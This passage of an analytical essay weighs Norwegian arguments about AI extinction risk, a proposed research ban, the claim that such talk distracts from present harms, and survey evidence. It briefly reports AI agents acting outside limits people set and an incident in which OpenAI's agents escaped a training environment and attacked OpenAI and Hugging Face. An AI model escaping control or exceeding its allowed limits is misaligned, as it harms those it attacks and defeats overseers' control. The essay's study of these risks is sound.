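The best point in this Norwegian criticism is about expertise. Judging whether an AI-designed virus could kill everyone requires an understanding of viruses, vaccines and epidemics, and building language models teaches people little about these. But virologists have experience with natural outbreaks and human laboratories, and the argument is about systems more capable than any human. Riegler, who wanted people to take a breath but not ignore the risk, also said that nobody can predict how far AI will have come in ten years. If he is right, it is hard to be confident in either Hubinger's number or Riegler's own denial.

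Hubinger's estimate is also a much stronger claim than the two premises, which include no deadline. A reader could think he is wildly wrong about the next decade and still accept both premises, though the case for an urgent ban would be weaker.

Kristian Wold of the non-profit Tryggere KI ("Safer AI") would not rule extinction out. He pointed to incidents that summer in which AI agents had acted outside the limits people had set for them, and worried about much smarter systems that were just as hard to control. He mentioned deadly viruses and swarms of small drones as possible methods, but called this speculation. He compared predicting what a superintelligence would do to guessing how Magnus Carlsen would beat him at chess, saying he could foresee every move only if he were as good as Carlsen.

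That is a fair answer to people who demand a detailed story before taking the risk seriously. But Wold knows Carlsen would win because both would start with the same pieces. People currently control the power stations, factories and armies, and even Carlsen would struggle if he started with little more than a king. So the risk depends a great deal on how quickly people hand those things over to AI.

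Ole-Christoffer Granmo, who leads an AI research centre at the University of Agder, had a similar concern. He told Resvoll that the technology had become much more powerful but was still unreliable, so the number of tasks we leave to it matters most. The risk arises both when systems act on their own and when people trust them too much, and it doesn't require superintelligence or hostile goals. It is a good reason to keep unreliable AI away from weapons and hospitals, but a much weaker reason to ban research.

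On the same day, Rune Hovland, the new head of AI at the Norwegian IT company Computas, urged developers to keep using AI. In *Ber utviklere fortsatt bruke KI, tross varsler*, Hovland (2026) calls existential risk from training the most advanced models a very real danger, but one for the AI giants and researchers to deal with. He argues that developers who build on finished models can do nothing about it from their desks, and that refusing to use AI because it could be dangerous is like refusing to use a knife because it could be a weapon.

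His advice is sensible for a programmer deciding whether to use a coding assistant, because one programmer's choice will hardly affect the risk. It works less well for the industry as a whole. If Sterri and Skjelbred are right about what keeps investors paying, customers help to fund the research that Hovland considers dangerous.

### Planning for something that may never come

Teknologirådet and NIM avoid deciding who is right about the probabilities. They agree with Goodwin that superintelligence does not exist, though they see signs of greater autonomy and some self-improvement in today's systems. In four scenarios for 2030, they assume that it does exist and ask what would happen to human rights. The scenario with many actors is titled "No one has control".

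The scenarios assume superintelligence by 2030 in order to explore the consequences, so they should not be cited as a Norwegian forecast. The main concern is power. Human rights law assumes states with duties and citizens with rights. A superintelligence would be a third actor, able to act for itself and possibly beyond the control of either. Courts would also struggle to review its decisions, because nobody could fully reconstruct the reasons for them.

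They argue that control is crucial even though superintelligence may never arrive, because losing control of increasingly autonomous systems could have serious consequences. That is a good answer to critics who think it is too early to worry, since governments prepare for many things that will probably not happen. But it is weaker support for a ban. A small chance of disaster is enough to justify inspections, technical requirements and research into control. Giving up the benefits of advanced AI for generations is a much greater sacrifice, and to justify it Sterri would need much better evidence that the danger is likely and that less drastic measures would fail.

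## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The distraction criticism is that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from harms AI does now. Someone can believe that AI might destroy humanity and still think, for this reason, that Sterri has his priorities wrong. People who make this criticism often also suspect the motives of companies that warn of disaster while selling the technology.

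Cappelen and colleagues questioned Sterri's strategy in their reply, but not his priorities or motives. Sterri and Peder Skjelbred do not defend those priorities. In a footnote, they assume the goal of avoiding an existential catastrophe and say nothing about the overall moral case for any strategy.

### What the critics say

In Norway, the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms has come from people who were not answering Sterri. Stenseng (2026), editor of the Norwegian IT publication *Computerworld*, asked in the headline of *KI-agenter* whether AI agents meant doomsday or a diversion. He was writing after an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a training environment and attacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX then called for regulation.

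Stenseng thought their warnings made people forget that rights holders were suing AI companies for taking their work as training material. He thought the warnings were also a sales pitch, because a technology that might destroy the world sounds very capable, and companies that have invested enormous sums for little revenue need customers. But he thought it would be wrong to underestimate the damage AI agents could do, or to believe that OpenAI had staged the incident. He wanted the companies to take responsibility immediately, including towards the people whose work they had used, and someone who fears extinction could agree with all these points.

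Nerland set out a different agenda in the newspaper *Aftenposten* when Sigbjørn Gjelsvik was minister for local government. According to a summary by Lund University, she wanted an AI policy that respects democracy and human rights. She worried that AI could worsen the effects of economic inequality, border controls and police surveillance, and that its growth would require more energy. She argued that politicians should decide what future they want before they decide on the technology. Extinction is not among these priorities, but the summary includes no complaint that anyone else's warnings were a distraction.

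A fuller version of the charge comes from AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that campaigns for accountability in the use of AI. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say they take long-term risks seriously, but they think superintelligence gets far too much attention while existing systems urgently need governing. Their criticism and Stenseng's combine four claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

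| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Attention and money are limited | Budgets, news coverage or parliamentary time that do not grow when a new danger becomes prominent |
| Talk of extinction takes them from present harms | Signs that present harms get less than they would have got without such talk |
| Present harms deserve them more | An estimate of the risk of extinction, and a moral view on how to weigh it against harms already happening |
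| AI companies gain | Sales, prestige or weaker regulation that the companies owe to the warnings |

### Whether one danger crowds out another

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes two possibilities. If the total amount of attention is fixed, more attention to extinction leaves less for everything else. But warnings of extinction might also make people take all of AI's effects more seriously, which could bring more attention to present harms.

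Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a year about the dangers of AI, 60 of them about present harms. Warnings of extinction then raise the total to 200, with 80 about present harms. The share about present harms has fallen from 60 to 40 percent, even though there are 20 more articles about them. Critics could be right that the share has fallen and still be wrong that present harms are getting less coverage.

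Häggström, who says he mostly sides with those worried about extinction, reports that AI ethics received more attention and resources in 2023 after two open letters had put extinction in the news. That counts against the idea that the two concerns compete for a fixed amount of both. However, the powerful model GPT-4 came out at about the same time, so interest might have risen just as much without the letters. He calls the effect of extinction talk on AI ethics an open empirical question.

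An experiment can separate the two explanations better. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines and short introductions about existential risks from AI, another about immediate harms, and a third about benefits, while a control group read none. Across the experiments, participants then judged how capable AI was of causing different dangers, how likely those dangers were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

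The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such catastrophes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the second increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

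One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger third experiment showed no such drop. Its participants also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

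This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not stop people from caring about discrimination or misinformation. It is much weaker evidence about funding and lawmaking, because participants could rate every danger highly, while a minister with time for one bill has to choose. Years of news coverage might also have effects that five headlines do not. No Norwegians took part in the study. Hoes concluded cautiously in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

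In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find little evidence that talk of extinction distracts lawmakers from present harms. They point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. These examples show that politicians can hear warnings about extinction and still act on present harms. But the examples are few and American, and nobody knows what the same politicians would have done without the warnings.

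Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean up their training data first, which someone worried about extinction might think would achieve little. One of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development. His affiliation is a reason to check the paper's examples carefully, but not to dismiss them.

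The charge of distraction is most plausible for funding, because a grant can be spent only once. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. This shows that the field is well funded, but not that work on present harms lost money, since a donor worried about extinction might otherwise have funded something unrelated to AI.

The trade-off is clearer with Norway's "AI billion", a fixed sum for research. Spending more of it on understanding models and making them safe, as Langsikt wanted, would have left less for other research. The loss to research on present harms could still have been small, because understanding how a model reaches its decisions also helps researchers find out whether it discriminates.

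### Effective altruism, longtermism and what matters most

Loi and colleagues direct much of their criticism at effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott note in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* that it has supporters among prominent technology entrepreneurs and philosophers, and many critics of its moral philosophy and its politics. Longtermism is the view that we should give a great deal of weight to how our actions affect the far future. In the strong version that Loi and colleagues criticise, those effects should dominate our decisions.

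In a made-up example of what worries them, a project lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, and a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. The project's expected benefit is therefore a million lives. That makes it look a hundred times as valuable as a hospital certain to save 10,000 people, even though the project will almost certainly make no difference.

Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities in such calculations are experts' personal judgements rather than measured frequencies, and that human rights and dignity do not fit into the calculations. They also think the method favours dangers that can be explained in a few causal steps. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could make countries less able to cooperate, which could leave humanity unable to deal with a threat to its existence. They consider this as plausible a route to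 the collapse of civilisation as misaligned AI, but say longtermists give it much less attention.

The critics' objections to counting future lives are good ones against anyone who uses such calculations to dismiss present harms. Sterri and Skjelbred do no such calculation, and the case for preventing extinction does not need one. About eight billion people are alive today, so a 1 percent chance of extinction within their lifetimes would mean 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people.

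That defence works only if the danger is fairly near. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of thousands of years, and if the catastrophe is centuries away, a ban would mostly protect people not yet born. Sterri would then need something closer to longtermism to explain why people today should give up the benefits of advanced AI. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues for dealing with more urgent harms first, especially as researchers have limited resources. This order makes sense if work on extinction risk can wait, but not if a global ban is needed soon and would take years to negotiate.

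The argument about existential risk can also cover the slower path to extinction through damaged democracies. Replying to the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, Cappelen and colleagues accept that risks can build up slowly, and say their model can include relatively weak AI systems that lead to extinction over hundreds of years. Sterri and Skjelbred worry that authoritarian governments would be less likely to cooperate on a ban, so they have their own reason to care about the surveillance and inequality that concern Nerland.

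Langsikt, whose name means "long term", has also addressed harms other than extinction. In its 2023 submission to the government, Senter for langsiktig politikk, as it was then called, cited a report by the Norwegian Consumer Council on discrimination. It proposed no measure aimed specifically at discrimination, and a critic could fairly object to that. Even so, its proposals to register high-risk systems and hold developers liable would help people whom AI harms today. More recently, ANE introduced Langsikt's AI commandments by warning that AI could reshape power and labour markets in ways that are hard to reverse. Nerland also wanted a debate about who gains power from AI.

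### Whether AI companies gain

Loi and colleagues argue that extinction is a convenient danger for AI companies to talk about, because profits are safe if AI stays under control and nobody will be left to care about them if it does not. They add that companies can look responsible by funding safety research while they avoid answering for the harms they cause now.

This leaves out a third possibility, that governments believe the warnings and restrict the companies. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation. The comparison is imperfect, because tobacco was already killing customers, while an AI company can warn about a system it has not yet built. Such a warning may cost the company little, whereas losing one of the copyright cases Stenseng mentions could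 be expensive.

Critics of effective altruism have also recently questioned the movement's finances and motives. In November 2026, Jacob Davis argued in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. The same month, in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams called the movement too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. He wants humanists to take the lead. He objects that the movement cannot be relied on to stop the industry, which is no reason to stop talking about extinction.

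Sterri is hard to portray as a helper of the AI industry, because the ban he has in mind would end its most ambitious research. In the short run, however, the faster automation that he and Skjelbred are prepared to support would benefit companies that sell AI. If the ban never came, these companies would keep those gains, whatever Sterri's motives.

### Job loss as a means to a ban

Sterri's work also addresses present harms. He wrote about the loss of work before he wrote about a ban, and he spent most of a 2023 talk on AI's electricity use, also one of Nerland's concerns. Automation leveraging centres the case for a ban on a harm that people can already see.

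He has probably chosen the right harm to mobilise people. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments saw job losses as one of the most pressing risks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that concern rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms such as disruption to employment. It adds that messages centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. If talk of extinction leaves most people unmoved, it is unlikely to be taking much of their attention away from other harms.

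But paying attention to a harm is different from trying to reduce it. Someone who thinks only about extinction might neglect the unemployed, but wouldn't stop others from helping them. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest opposing some of that help to keep workers angry, which is open to a more serious moral objection than distraction. Their plan also does nothing for people whom AI harms in other ways, such as those the police wrongly single out.

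Sterri and Skjelbred call the choice between preventing harm and making use of it perhaps the central question for social movements, and they place it in a long tradition. Their examples are whether socialists should oppose reforms that improve workers' lives, in case the reforms make workers content with capitalism, and whether people who want to abolish animal farming should oppose better conditions for the animals.

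The comparison does not remove the problem of who bears the harm. Socialists who opposed reforms could at least promise workers a revolution that would benefit them. Sterri and Skjelbred hope to freeze AI at a level where it cannot "further imperil human employment", which would protect people who still have jobs. Those who had already lost theirs might not get them back, since a ban on research would leave existing systems in use. They would have suffered most for the ban and might gain little from it beyond the lower risk of extinction that everyone would share.

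The case for withholding help also depends on the claim that measures to soften the costs of automation "might prevent mobilisation", which Sterri and Skjelbred barely support. Such measures might instead help people mobilise, because those who can pay their rent have more time to attend meetings and can better afford to strike. If so, Sterri could campaign for both a ban and generous unemployment support.
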